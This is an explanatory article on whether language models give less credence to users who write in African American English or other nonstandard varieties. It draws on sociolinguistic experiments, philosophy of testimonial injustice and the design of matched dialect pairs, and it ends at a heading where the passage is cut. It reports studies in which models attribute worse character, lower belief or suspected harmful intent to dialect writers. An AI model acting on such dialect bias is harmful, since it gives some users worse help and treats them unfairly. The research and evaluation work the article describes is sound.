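# Do language models give less credence to users who write in nonstandard dialects?

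## Dialect, credibility and the ways a model can misjudge a writer

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text to write plausible continuations of, or replies to, what users type. Many users don't write standard English. Some write in a regional or ethnic dialect, some learned English late, and almost everyone makes typos. People tend to judge how clever, honest or educated a writer or speaker is from such English. Because language models learn from text that people wrote, linguists and computer scientists have asked whether the models do the same, and in particular whether they give a claim less credence (treat it as less probable) when it is written in a nonstandard dialect.

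### Dialect, register, second-language English and misspelling

A dialect is a variety of a language that a community shares, with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Standard American English (SAE), the variety used in most US schooling, publishing and formal writing, is also a dialect. A nonstandard dialect is one that schools and publishers do not treat as the norm. Calling a dialect nonstandard does not mean it is faulty. The nonstandard dialect that comes up most in research on language models is African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak and which some papers call African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

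AAE has rules, and a sentence can break them. *She be working*, with the habitual *be*, means that she works regularly, while *she working* means that she is working now. *She be working right now* is therefore wrong in AAE, much as *she usually works right now* is odd in SAE. A reader who takes habitual *be* for a mistaken *is* gets both the grammar and the meaning wrong. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, give an example that begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", which describes every such waking. Their list of AAE features also includes *finna* for the immediate future, *ain't* as a general negator, and the absence of *is* and *are* in the present tense.

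Register is the level of formality of a text, and any speaker can change it with the occasion. The same person writes one way to a friend and another way to a judge, in AAE as in SAE. Second-language English carries traces of the writer's first language, often in word order or in the use of *the* and *a*, and in a learner those traces shift as the learning goes on. (Where a whole country uses English as a second language, as Nigeria does, the result can settle into a dialect with norms of its own.) A misspelling is a slip that the writer would usually correct on noticing it. Here is one complaint in each form:

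| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| SAE | My landlord often ignores my messages about the heat. |
| AAE | My landlord be ignoring my messages about the heat. |
| Casual register | landlord's always ghosting me about the heat lol |
| Second-language English | My landlord ignores often my messages about the heat. |
| Misspelling | My landlord offen ignors my mesages about the heat. |

Real messages mix these forms. The example sentence from Hofmann and colleagues also has *cus* for *because* and *feelin* for *feeling*, so a reader who thinks badly of its writer may be reacting to the spelling, the grammar or both. Not every odd spelling is a mistake. Nguyen and Rosseel (2025), in *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter*, point out that *c u tonite* means the same as *see you tonight* but gives a different impression of the sender. Earlier research they review links unconventional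 spelling with youth, informality and lower perceived intelligence.

### How people judge a speaker

Attitudes to a way of speaking are hard to measure because voices differ. If listeners prefer an English speaker to a French one, they may just like that person's voice. In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues in Montreal avoided this problem by recording the same person in both languages. As Soukup recounts in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, four bilingual men each read aloud a two-and-a-half-minute passage of philosophical French prose and its English translation. English Canadian and French Canadian college students from the Montreal area then rated the voices on personality traits, believing that each recording came from a different man. Linguists call this the matched-guise technique. *Judging Personality from Language Usage*, a later paper on a Filipino case,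 describes the further precaution of never playing one speaker's two recordings in a row.

Both groups of students, including the French Canadians, rated the English guises higher on certain traits, according to a course handout by Schiffman, of the University of Pennsylvania. The French Canadians rated the French guises higher on others, such as kindness and religiosity. Laur (2016), in *Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal*, describes a 2004 matched-guise study that used a representative sample of Montreal's population, and concludes that some of the early interpretations need adjusting. Researchers now apply a version of the matched-guise technique to language models.

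Unlike studies of trait ratings, *Perceptual and Phonetic Experiments on American English Dialect Identification* (Purnell, Idsardi and Baugh, 1999) measured a practical consequence for the speaker, which was whether he got an appointment to see an apartment. Baugh grew up in inner-city Philadelphia and Los Angeles and can speak AAE, SAE and Chicano English, a dialect of many Mexican Americans. He telephoned landlords around San Francisco who had advertised apartments, calling each one once in each dialect. He varied the order, waited at least half an hour between calls, and used a different name and return number for each dialect. Every call opened with the same sentence about the advertisement. The table gives the percentage of calls that led to an appointment, next to the white share of each area's population in the 1990 census.

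| Area | White residents (%) | SAE (%) | AAE (%) | Chicano English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Palo Alto | 31.7 | 57.6 | 79.3 | 61.9 |
| Oakland | 32.5 | 68.7 | 72.0 | 58.3 |
| San Francisco | 53.6 | 71.9 | 63.5 | 53.2 |
| Palo Alto | 84.9 | 63.1 | 48.3 | 31.9 |
| Woodside | 94.7 | 70.1 | 28.7 | 21.8 |

Purnell and colleagues compare each figure with 50 percent, treating that as chance, but comparing AAE and SAE calls within the same town is more informative. In Woodside the AAE caller got an appointment less than half as often as the SAE caller, while in East Palo Alto the AAE caller did better. Landlords would produce that reversal if they guessed the caller's race and then decided whether the caller belonged in the neighborhood, but not if they simply disliked nonstandard speech or had trouble understanding it.

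The landlords could certainly have guessed the caller's group from his voice. When 421 Stanford students heard one sentence from each of many speakers, between 84 and 91 percent matched Baugh's three guises to the group he intended. Fifty students in Delaware heard only the word *hello*, about four tenths of a second long, and still named the right dialect 72 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. They did worse on the AAE *hello*, recognizing it in only 46 percent of cases and mistaking it for SAE in 42 percent. The main reservation about the housing result is that it rests on a single caller who knew the study's purpose.

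Courts often have to decide whether to believe a speaker, whereas a landlord can turn a caller away without doubting anything the caller said. Hofmann and colleagues summarize an experiment by King and others (2022) in which people found a Black speaker less trustworthy, less educated, harder to understand and more criminal when the speaker gave an alibi in AAE rather than SAE. They also cite Rickford and King (2016) on criminal cases in which speakers of AAE were mistranscribed or misunderstood.

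### Whether an accent makes a claim less believable

Most experiments that measure whether people believe a claim test foreign accents, not dialects. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) asked people to judge claims instead of speakers. Their 28 listeners, all native speakers of American English, heard 45 trivia statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel." The statements were split equally among native speakers, people with a mild foreign accent and people with a heavy one. Listeners rated each statement by marking a 14-centimeter line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". The marks averaged 7.59 centimeters for native speakers, 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones, a gap of about 5 percent of the line.

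The experimenter had told listeners that the speakers were only reading out sentences she had given them. She also had each listener record a few such sentences first, so that nobody would think the speaker's own knowledge mattered. Lev-Ari and Keysar concluded that this ruled out prejudice, and they attributed the gap to effort, since accented speech is harder to follow and listeners mistake the difficulty for a sign that the statement is false. In an earlier study of print, people judged the statement that Osorno is in Chile truer when the color of the type made it easier to read. In a second experiment, the researchers warned 27 listeners that difficulty might affect belief. These listeners no longer gave lower ratings to speakers with mild accents, but still did so for heavy accents (6.9 against 7.47 for native speakers). The measurements are more secure than the conclusion about prejudice,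 because knowing that a speaker is only reciting removes one reason for doubt, but a dislike of foreign voices could still lower the ratings.

Other laboratories have had trouble finding the effect. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, played 65 listeners in Texas trivia statements spoken by people from Brazil and Korea and by a native speaker, and found no difference in how true the listeners believed the statements to be. They also tested directly whether speech that takes more effort to understand is believed less. Background noise made native speech harder to understand but not less believable, although those groups were small, from 12 to 26 people. In their last study, 60 people heard spoken product reviews and estimated what each product should cost. A separate group had rated the foreign reviewers as much harder to understand than the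 native ones (3.54 against 1.05 on a seven-point scale), but the foreign reviewers changed the price estimates just as much.

The largest reported effect has also been checked the most closely. In a 2021 study by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari, British listeners rated the truth of statements on a scale from 0 to 100, giving British speakers about 60 and Polish speakers about 38. Among listeners who had first heard some stories in Polish-accented English, the gap shrank to 14 points. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated the study with the same recordings, a plan registered in advance and 216 participants. They found no effect of accent or of hearing the stories, and average ratings for both accents, with and without the stories, fell between 53 and 55.

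The listeners in the repeat understood the accent better than the original ones did. Those without practice in the accent wrote down about 50 of 60 Polish-accented words correctly, compared with about 36 in the 2021 study. As Barlow and colleagues say, listeners who have no trouble understanding an accent can't show whether such trouble lowers belief. The experiments with noise and product reviews are harder to discount. On this evidence, a foreign accent may lower belief in a stranger's claim under some conditions, but nobody has established which ones. It would be rash to assume the effect exists in people, let alone that a machine has inherited it.

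### How a language model could learn these judgments

Developers first train a language model to predict text. They split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token without seeing what follows. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. If words such as *lazy* or *suspect* appear more often near AAE than near SAE in novels, comment threads and news reports, a model that predicts such text well will give those words a higher probability after an AAE sentence, even though nobody wrote a rule about dialect. In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the language model toward answers that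 the reward model scores highly.

The second stage can correct open insults left over from the first, because raters see them and mark them down. But raters do not normally see how the model would have answered the same person writing in SAE, so a slightly curt or suspicious answer looks acceptable. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, Chowdhury Abdullah, who has tested ten models on four varieties of English, says that the bias lies in the probabilities of words, so the usual checks on finished text miss it. Abdullah's co-author Rita Orji adds that an automated screening tool handles thousands of applications, while a prejudiced landlord works one phone call at a time.

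Hofmann and colleagues infer from the human evidence that the training text contains stereotypes about AAE speakers and that models learn them. The inference is reasonable, but they did not trace any particular judgment to any particular text. Nguyen and Rosseel provide some support from spelling. They gave people and models the same pairs of tweets, identical except for one word (*nvr* or *never*, say), and asked how formal each tweet was and how careful and how old its writer seemed. The two sets of ratings generally correlated strongly, though their spread differed. But a model that rates the writer of *nvr* as careless may only have learned what readers think of such writers, and may not treat them differently. Listening effort, the mechanism that Lev-Ari and Keysar proposed, has no obvious counterpart in a model. The closest is that a model may have been trained on less AAE than SAE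 and so may read it less accurately.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: *My grandma be locking herself out. How do I open her back door without a key?* Studies of models have measured four separate things that could go wrong here.

- Assumptions about the writer are what the model's output attributes to the person behind the message, such as a level of schooling, a job or a character.
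- Belief in the report is the probability the model gives to what the writer says has happened, in this case that the grandmother keeps getting locked out. When people disbelieve someone out of prejudice about who is speaking, philosophers call it testimonial injustice.
- Suspected intent is the probability the model gives to a harmful purpose, here that the writer plans to burgle the house.
- The answer is what the user receives: a refusal, or help that is more or less correct, complete and polite.

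Any of these can change without the others. A model might judge the writer to be poorly educated and still believe that the grandmother habitually locks herself out. It might believe this but suspect that a relative plans to rob her. Or it might think no worse of the writer and suspect no one, but still give worse help because it misread *be locking* as a single event. It would then recommend a locksmith, when someone who locks herself out every week needs to leave a spare key with a neighbor.

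People can also think less of a speaker without showing any less belief in what the speaker says. Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, recorded 20 native speakers of Italian and 20 foreigners from 16 countries. A panel of 109 Italians rated the foreign voices lower on eight of eleven traits, including competence (4.69 against 5.20 on a seven-point scale) and honesty (4.14 against 4.72). Sixty other Italians judged whether trivia statements in those voices were true, half of them hearing only natives and half only foreigners. New statements scored 3.58 out of 6 in native voices and 3.50 in foreign ones, a difference well within chance, though with groups that small the study could have missed a modest effect.

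People sometimes even think less of a speaker but believe them more. Lorenzoni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs that used written statements, so the claims were equally easy to understand. Readers believed the statements more when they thought a foreigner had made them, perhaps because they assumed a foreigner knew things they did not. In a master's thesis, Kuyucu (2025), *Telaffuzda Kaybolmak*, listeners rated speakers with nonstandard accents as less competent than standard speakers but more truthful, because they seemed warmer. A model might likewise describe AAE writers with unkind adjectives but believe them as readily as anyone else, and a test that collects only adjectives would not detect this.

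## Deciding what equal credence would require

Suppose a model puts the probability that a landlord is ignoring a tenant's messages at 0.8 when the tenant writes in SAE and at 0.7 when the tenant writes in AAE. The model has treated the two complaints differently, but we can't tell from the difference alone which estimate is wrong. The 0.8 may be too high, the 0.7 may be too low, or both may be wrong. To claim that a model believes AAE writers too little, we need a view of how much belief they are due. Philosophers have debated this question for human hearers, and much of that debate also applies to language models.

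### Fricker on credibility deficits

In the philosopher Miranda Fricker's terms, a speaker suffers a credibility deficit when a hearer believes them less than the evidence of their reliability warrants, and has a credibility excess when a hearer believes them more than it warrants. Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, uses accent as an early example. Even a bigoted hearer will seldom reject an obviously true statement because of how the speaker sounds. More often, the prejudice lowers the speaker's credibility a little, which is sometimes enough to stop the hearer from believing a statement. A test that recorded only whether a model accepts or rejects a claim would miss many of these small shifts.

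Fricker thinks a hearer obviously has a duty to match the credibility she gives a speaker to the evidence that he is telling the truth. Failing to do so isn't always unjust, though. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks up an academic she is talking to, finds his name under medical sciences and takes him for a doctor, when he is in fact a specialist in medical ethics. As a result, she gives too little weight to his criticism of a theory in her field. Her mistake is innocent, and Fricker says that even if she had searched carelessly, she would have been stupid but not unjust.

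Giving a speaker too little credence is a testimonial injustice only if prejudice is the cause. *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons* (Davis, 2016) quotes Fricker's definition of prejudice as a disparaging generalization about a group, held despite counter-evidence because of an ethically bad emotional investment. The central cases involve prejudice about a social identity, such as race or class, that affects a person in different parts of life. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom an all-white jury in 1930s Alabama convicts of rape, although his lawyer has shown that he could not have caused the injuries. Fricker contrasts the jury with a panel of journal referees who dislike a research method and so disbelieve papers that use it. The researchers who wrote those papers suffer a testimonial injustice too (Fricker counts writing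 as testimony), but the prejudice doesn't affect them outside their work. Prejudice against AAE looks more like the jury's, since listeners have reacted badly to the dialect both when a caller asked about an apartment and when a speaker gave an alibi.

*What is the characteristic wrong of testimonial injustice?* (Pettigrew, 2023) gives a numerical example. Cal, a visitor to Glasgow, has no idea whether the station is to his left or his right until Elspeth, a local, tells him it is to the right. His evidence warrants a credence of 0.85 in what she says, but his credence is only 0.7 because he underrates women's competence at giving directions. If a man had told him, it would have been 0.85. Elspeth's deficit is 0.15, whether we compare Cal's credence with what his evidence warrants or with the credence he would have given a man. The two methods agree only because Cal judges men correctly.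 If he would have given a man 0.95, the gap between the sexes would be 0.25, but Elspeth's deficit would still be 0.15.

In a variation, Elspeth wears the badge of a mountaineering society. Cal should now be 99 percent sure that she is right, but he is only 90 percent sure. She still has a deficit, even though he trusts her a great deal, probably more than he trusts himself. So a model that gives AAE writers high credence may still be giving them less than it should.

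Philosophers disagree about whether a credibility deficit matters when it doesn't change the outcome. Pettigrew describes a police officer who, out of prejudice, disbelieves a woman's report that her husband has threatened her, but sends officers anyway because the rules require it. Pettigrew counts this as an injustice even though the woman gets the response she needed. Perrine, in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, doubts that speakers are harmed in the exchange itself if the hearer still believes them, but less readily. Whoever is right, a test that measured only the help the woman got would not detect the officer's disbelief.

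### Too much credibility, and none at all

Fricker holds that a credibility excess does not wrong the person who receives it on any single occasion. The closest case to an exception is a member of a ruling elite whose confident manner and distinctive accent win him so much deference over the years that he becomes closed-minded. The philosopher José Medina objects that looking at exchanges one by one is short-sighted, because credibility is comparative and giving one person too much is linked to giving another too little.

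Davis objects from the other side, using cases in which prejudice leads people to overrate someone. A man in a shop asks a woman where the dryer sheets are. When she says she doesn't work there, he replies that he knows, "but you're a woman!" In another example, students stuck on an algebra problem ask an Asian-American student nearby because they have heard that Asian-Americans are good at math. In both cases, people credit a stranger with knowledge because of a stereotype, and treat one member of the group as interchangeable with any other. Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, gives the harsher case of a Black man whom people take for an expert on drugs because he is Black. A model could make the same mistake by believing AAE writers more readily about drugs and less readily about tax law. The two errors might cancel out in an average across topics, so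 a test should report each topic separately.

Lackey also argues that a person can suffer an injustice while getting exactly the credibility the evidence warrants. Suppose every citizen is owed a $10,000 tax break, and Black citizens get it, but white citizens get $20,000 because they are white. This is unjust even though Black citizens get what they are owed. Similarly, suppose tenants' reports are right 75 percent of the time in both dialects, but a model gives a credence of 0.75 to reports in AAE and 0.85 to reports in SAE. Fricker would find no credibility deficit here, while Lackey would say the AAE writers are worse off than they should be.

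The difference starts to matter when two people contradict each other. Fricker says credibility is not generally scarce, and Lackey agrees about ordinary disagreements. If two people disagree about whether a restaurant is open, both can be credible even though one is mistaken. But when one must be lying, as with many conflicting accounts of a rape, believing one means disbelieving the other. If a housing office used the model above to compare an AAE-writing tenant's account with an SAE-writing landlord's, the landlord would start ten points ahead.

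Some hearers never judge a speaker's credibility at all. Lackey describes male scientists who form no opinion about their female colleagues' reliability because they have no intention of relying on them. Although the men haven't misjudged anyone's credibility, they miss data they need and shut the women out of the work. Lackey doesn't conclude that everyone must assess everyone. A surgeon in the middle of an operation, for example, need not consider whether the nurses are right about the weather. But where a hearer ought to be listening, declining to assess can be worse than a low assessment. Language models also decline to assess speakers. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a game about guessing which urn a chip came from, models often gave a reporter's word no weight, at rates that varied with the reporter's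 stated race.

### Whether a model can commit the wrong

Fricker traces the wrong of testimonial injustice to an "ethical poison" in the hearer's judgment, which she identifies as prejudice. If prejudice requires a bad emotional investment, a language model may not be capable of it. A model that gives too little credence to AAE writers would then resemble the ethicist who mistook a colleague for a doctor, except that it would repeat the mistake with every AAE writer.

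Other accounts require less. Perrine argues that prejudice is unnecessary, and that people suffer testimonial injustice whenever something interferes in an important way with their capacity to give knowledge to others. Software that screens complaints could do that. Petruzella (2025) reports in *The Inconsistency Critique* that the philosopher Sanford Goldberg takes the injustice to be the hearer's failure to meet an obligation, whether or not the speaker is harmed. That makes it easier to criticize a hearer whose disbelief has no visible effect, but Goldberg still has in mind a hearer who shows an identity prejudice. Arnold and colleagues point to a bias that arises instead from the correction for prejudice. Developers train models not to judge people by race, and the models respond by disregarding what some of those people report.

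The term "testimonial injustice" can also be applied too broadly. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, use it when a system processes a message in Swahili less well than the same message in English, since the system in effect treats the Swahili speaker's word as less reliable. But failing to understand a message is different from disbelieving it, and better comprehension would not help if the system understood the message and still doubted it. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) applies the term to a January 2023 test in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 for false information. That test shows which falsehoods the model will repeat, but not how much credence it gives the user.

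People are easier to blame than models. A finished model doesn't revise itself after a study finds errors, but its developer can revise it, and a developer who knows of a deficit and leaves it in place can no longer call it an innocent mistake. The people who rely on the output have duties too. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023) objects to doctors letting a computed risk score for opioid misuse decide how far to believe a patient, partly because spurious correlations can misclassify people from disadvantaged groups, and partly because software spreads the same mistake widely. A credibility deficit is only the difference between the credence a writer gets and the credence the writer is due, so researchers can measure it without settling these questions of blame and duty. Calling the deficit an injustice requires a further argument about its cause.

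### Three standards

There are at least three ways to say what credence a writer is due.

- Under the matched-pair standard, a model gives the same credence to both members of a matched pair, which is two texts with the same meaning in two varieties. If a complaint gets 0.8 in SAE, it gets 0.8 in AAE.
- Under the reliability standard, a model's credence matches how often writers are actually right, within each group separately. Of the reports by AAE writers to which the model gives 0.8, 80 percent are true, and the same holds for SAE writers.
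- Under the no-use standard, a model makes no use of dialect at all in arriving at a credence.

The matched-pair standard concerns a model's results, while the no-use standard concerns how the model reaches them. A model that marked every AAE writer down by a tenth and then added the same amount back would meet the first standard but break the second. Taken literally, the no-use standard would also do harm, because a model that ignored dialect altogether would misread the habitual *be* in *My landlord be ignoring my messages*. It would then be assessing a different claim and might well give it a different credence, which would break the matched-pair standard. The no-use standard makes sense only if it bars the model from using dialect to judge the writer but still lets it use dialect to understand the message.

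Each standard also permits models that nobody would want. A model that gave every report a credence of 0.5 would satisfy both the matched-pair and no-use standards. A model that gave every report the average for its writer's group, however good or bad the report was, would satisfy the reliability standard.

The reliability standard is close to Fricker's duty to match credibility to the evidence, but as Lackey reads it, Fricker's duty concerns only the evidence a hearer actually has. Lackey points out that bigots often believe in accordance with their evidence, because they have surrounded themselves with people and news that support what they already think. Hearers are also answerable for the evidence they should have had. A model trained on text that disparaged AAE speakers might match its evidence perfectly, so it is better to compare its credences with how often the writers are right than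 with its training text.

### Whether style is evidence

Someone who defends using dialect to judge a user's credibility can reply that style is evidence. How people write correlates with their schooling, age and first language, which correlate with what they know, so a reader who ignores this evidence will be wrong more often.

Even if writing style correlates with schooling, and schooling with accuracy, style may not correlate with accuracy, because the two correlations may come from different groups of people. Schooling also matters more for some subjects than for others. It may help someone explain a tax rule, but it has little to do with whether they can accurately report that the heat is off in their apartment, and much of what users report is of that kind.

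Even where a group difference exists, a reader may have no use for it. Take an invented example with two groups of writers, A and B, who write in different dialects. (It doesn't matter which group writes in which.) In both groups, specific reports, with dates and names, are right 90 percent of the time and vague ones 60 percent. The only difference is that 70 percent of group A's reports are specific, against 50 percent of group B's. The overall accuracy of each group is then:

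- Group A: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81
- Group B: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

Dialect does predict accuracy here, with a gap of six percentage points between the two groups. The table compares four readers, each of whom makes the best use of what they can see. The last column gives the average squared difference between the reader's credence and the truth when the two groups send equal numbers of reports. A true report counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better.

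| What the reader uses | Specific, A | Specific, B | Vague, A | Vague, B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.1716 |
| Dialect only | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.1707 |
| Specificity only | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.1500 |
| Dialect and specificity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.1500 |

A reader who can see how specific a report is gains no accuracy from knowing its dialect. A reader who can't see this gains little, since dialect lowers the error by 0.0009 and specificity lowers it by 0.0216, 24 times as much. A reader who relies on specificity also meets all three standards. Matched reports get the same credence, dialect plays no part, and the credences average 0.81 for group A and 0.75 for group B, as they should.

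Testers who collected real messages from both groups and compared the average credence would therefore find a six-point gap even in a reader who had done nothing wrong. They would need matched pairs, or at least messages that are equally specific, to find out whether dialect itself makes a difference.

A reader can also go wrong by adjusting for dialect after already accounting for specificity. Suppose someone judges each report by how specific it is, then subtracts six percentage points for group B because they have heard that group B is less reliable. The credences for group B fall to 0.84 and 0.54, which average 0.69 for a group that is right 75 percent of the time. This reader has counted the vagueness twice. People who call dialect "evidence" usually mean that the groups differ on average, but someone who has read the report learns nothing more from those averages.

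Some features of a text are still relevant. If a user misspells the name of a drug so that it could be either of two medicines, a careful reader should be less sure which one the user took. But that doubt is about what the message means, and the reader would have it about anyone who made the same mistake.

### When a difference remains

The two standards conflict if specific reports from group A are still right 90 percent of the time but those from group B are right only 86 percent of the time, and nothing else in the messages explains the gap. To meet the reliability standard while treating specific and vague reports separately, a model has to give specific reports a credence of 0.90 when they come from group A and 0.86 when they come from group B, which violates the matched-pair standard. If the two groups send equal numbers of specific reports, the best single figure is 0.88, which is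 two points too low for group A and two points too high for group B.

Whether to accept such a gap depends on where the figures came from. Goldberg, in Petruzella's account, warns against "contaminated evidence", meaning evidence whose standing depends on the prejudice in question. An agency that seldom investigates complaints written in AAE will confirm few of them, and its records will make AAE writers look unreliable. Courts that mistranscribe AAE testimony will find contradictions in it that the witness never uttered. A gap may also come from an unrecorded feature of the messages, as specificity would have been in the first example if no one had checked for it.

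If the gap is real, ignoring it has a downside that the philosopher Tamar Gendler describes in *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011). She argues that in a society where race correlates with many other things, people must either ignore those correlations and lose information or use them and treat individuals unfairly, so nobody can be both fully fair and fully rational. Gendler draws on experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues on what they call forbidden base rates, where a base rate is how common something is in a group. Participants setting insurance premiums took a neighborhood's fire risk into account, but many refused to once they learned that the high-risk neighborhoods were mostly Black.

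Katherine Puddifoot, in *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias* (2017), answers that stereotypes also lead people into error, even when they reflect something true. People who apply a stereotype tend to notice and remember the details that fit it and overlook the rest. A reader who ignored the 4-point gap might therefore judge individual reports more accurately than one who tried to use it. Researchers would need to test whether the same is true of a language model.

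Ignoring a small gap between groups also adds little error. With two groups of equal size, it adds the square of half the gap to the average squared error, which is 0.0004 for a gap of 4 points. The gap would have to be 40 points to add 0.04, and a difference that large between people describing their own lives would be astonishing.

Several philosophers go further and argue that morality limits what a person may believe about someone else, even when good statistics support the belief. Rima Basu, in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), argues that a belief can wrong a person whether or not anyone acts on it. Sarah Moss, in *Moral Encroachment* (2018), argues that moral considerations bear on whether a belief is justified. On Moss's view, someone who judges an individual by group statistics often ought to keep in mind that this person may be an exception. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, in *The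 Rational Impermissibility of Accepting (Some) Racial Generalizations* (2020), argues that a person may think something likely and still not be entitled to treat it as settled, because errors of this kind repeatedly fall on the same people.

In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), Georgi Gardiner rejects the idea that moral facts can change how well evidence supports a belief. Gardiner argues that the racist beliefs in these philosophers' examples generally fail by ordinary standards of evidence, because the believer has jumped from a statistic about a group to a conclusion about a person. This seems right about outright beliefs such as "this tenant is lying", which a figure of 86 percent would never support. But it doesn't help with a credence of 0.86, because someone who holds that credence hasn't made the jump.

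Bolinger's distinction is the most useful one for models because it draws attention to how a model's credence is used. A chatbot helping a tenant write to a landlord would produce the same letter at a credence of 0.86 or 0.90. But a housing office that opens a case only when the credence reaches 0.88 would open one for every specific report from group A and none from group B, even though 86 percent of group B's specific reports are true. Avoiding that disparity, which results from a 4-point difference in reliability, is worth an extra squared error of 0.0004.

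The matched-pair standard is therefore the sensible default for testing models. It needs a second test, using reports whose truth is known, because a model that doubts everyone equally would otherwise pass. Anyone who wants a model to use dialect as evidence of reliability should have to show that reliability still differs between dialects after the model has accounted for what the message says, and that the data showing this difference don't reflect earlier disbelief of the dialect's speakers.

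### Facts, competence and purposes

Trusting users can mean thinking that they are honest, that they know what they are talking about, or that they mean no harm. Pettigrew separates the first two. The jury thinks Tom Robinson is lying. In *The Talented Mr Ripley*, another of Fricker's examples, Herbert Greenleaf thinks Marge Sherwood is sincere when she accuses Tom Ripley of murder, but attributes her suspicion to "female intuition". A hearer who doubts a speaker's competence may think that the speaker uses a bad method, uses a good one badly, or has not been able to get the evidence.

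These doubts call for different responses from a chatbot. If a user who is about to replace a socket says the power is off, the model can assume the user is honest and still suggest checking with a voltage tester, because people sometimes switch off the wrong breaker. That is good advice for everyone, but it would reveal a credibility deficit if only AAE writers received it.

The reliability standard is harder to apply to judgments about users' purposes, because developers seldom learn what users went on to do. The matched-pair standard is easy to apply, since it requires that a request that seems innocent in SAE also seem innocent in AAE. Group statistics would be a poor guide to a user's purpose even if developers had them. If burglars sent one in 10,000 requests from one group and two in 10,000 from another, the second group's rate would be twice as high, but 9,998 of every 10,000 of its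 requests would still be innocent.

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should treat users. When these documents discuss trust, they deal mainly with users' purposes and who users claim to be. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to treat a user by default like "a relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted adult member of the public". It says that Claude usually can't verify who is writing, and suggests imagining the range of people who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the best response across all of them. This leaves open whether a request in AAE and the same request in SAE count as one message or two. Under the matched-pair standard they are one message, so Claude should imagine the same range of senders for both.

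OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose for its models. The original, from May 2024, told them to assume the best intentions from users. The February 2025 update tells them to use the same reasoning and standards in similar situations, ignoring demographic details when they are irrelevant and acknowledging them when they are relevant. That rule settles the first version of the example, in which dialect adds nothing to what the report already shows, but not the second, in which people who agree about all the figures can still disagree about whether dialect is relevant.

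## Writing the same message in two varieties

The matched-pair standard requires pairs of texts that mean the same thing, which are harder to write than they seem. If the AAE version of a complaint is vaguer or ruder than the SAE version, a model may give it less credence for that reason rather than because of the dialect. Researchers mainly create pairs by translating real AAE messages into SAE, converting SAE text into AAE using grammatical rules, converting it using a language model, or writing both versions by hand.

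### Translating real messages

Researchers have repeatedly used one set of pairs that began as tweets. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, looked for AAE in 59.2 million tweets sent in the US in 2013. Twitter didn't provide users' race, so they matched each tweet's location to a census area of 600 to 3,000 people and averaged the racial makeup of the places each person tweeted from. They fitted a statistical model that learned which words go with which neighborhoods and scored each tweet by its words. A tweet in SAE from a mostly Black neighborhood could therefore get a low score for AAE.

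The scores agree with what linguists know about the dialect. Thirty of the 31 respellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, such as *sholl* for *sure*, were more typical of the vocabulary the model linked to Black neighborhoods. Habitual *be* was about 12 times as common in tweets the model matched to Black neighborhoods as in those matched to white ones. But a neighborhood is only a rough guide to a writer, and Blodgett and colleagues point out that some African Americans don't speak AAE and some people from other groups do.

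Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, took tweets of at least 15 words that this model had scored at 99.9 percent or higher. They paid US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to translate the tweets into SAE, which gave 2,019 pairs. The AAE tweets are unlikely to be caricatures, since real people wrote them for their own purposes. The SAE versions are more of a problem, because the researchers told the workers to fix capitals and punctuation, remove emoticons, and replace *lol* with something like *That's funny*.

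In the sample pair that came with the instructions, "So the hubby is out kickin it for him and his brutha bday" becomes "my husband is celebrating for his and his brother's birthday". The clearest AAE grammar in the original is the missing possessive ending on *brutha*. But the translation also replaces the slang, the abbreviation and the pet name, and drops a sad face. If a model rates the first writer lower, the cause may be informality rather than dialect. The spelling of *brutha* is also weak evidence of AAE, because the similar *brotha* was the only one of 31 respellings to fail Blodgett's test, apparently because it is now so widely used.

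Native speakers of AAE judged 90 percent of a sample of 156 pairs to be equivalent in meaning. If that holds for the whole set, about 200 of the 2,019 pairs differ in meaning, which could matter a lot to a study looking for small shifts in credence. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) still use these pairs because each one expresses the same intent in both varieties, though they warn that the set may not reflect the variety within AAE or SAE. The tweets are also casual conversation by design, so researchers who want messages such as complaints to a housing office usually have to start with SAE text and translate it into AAE.

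### Converting by rule

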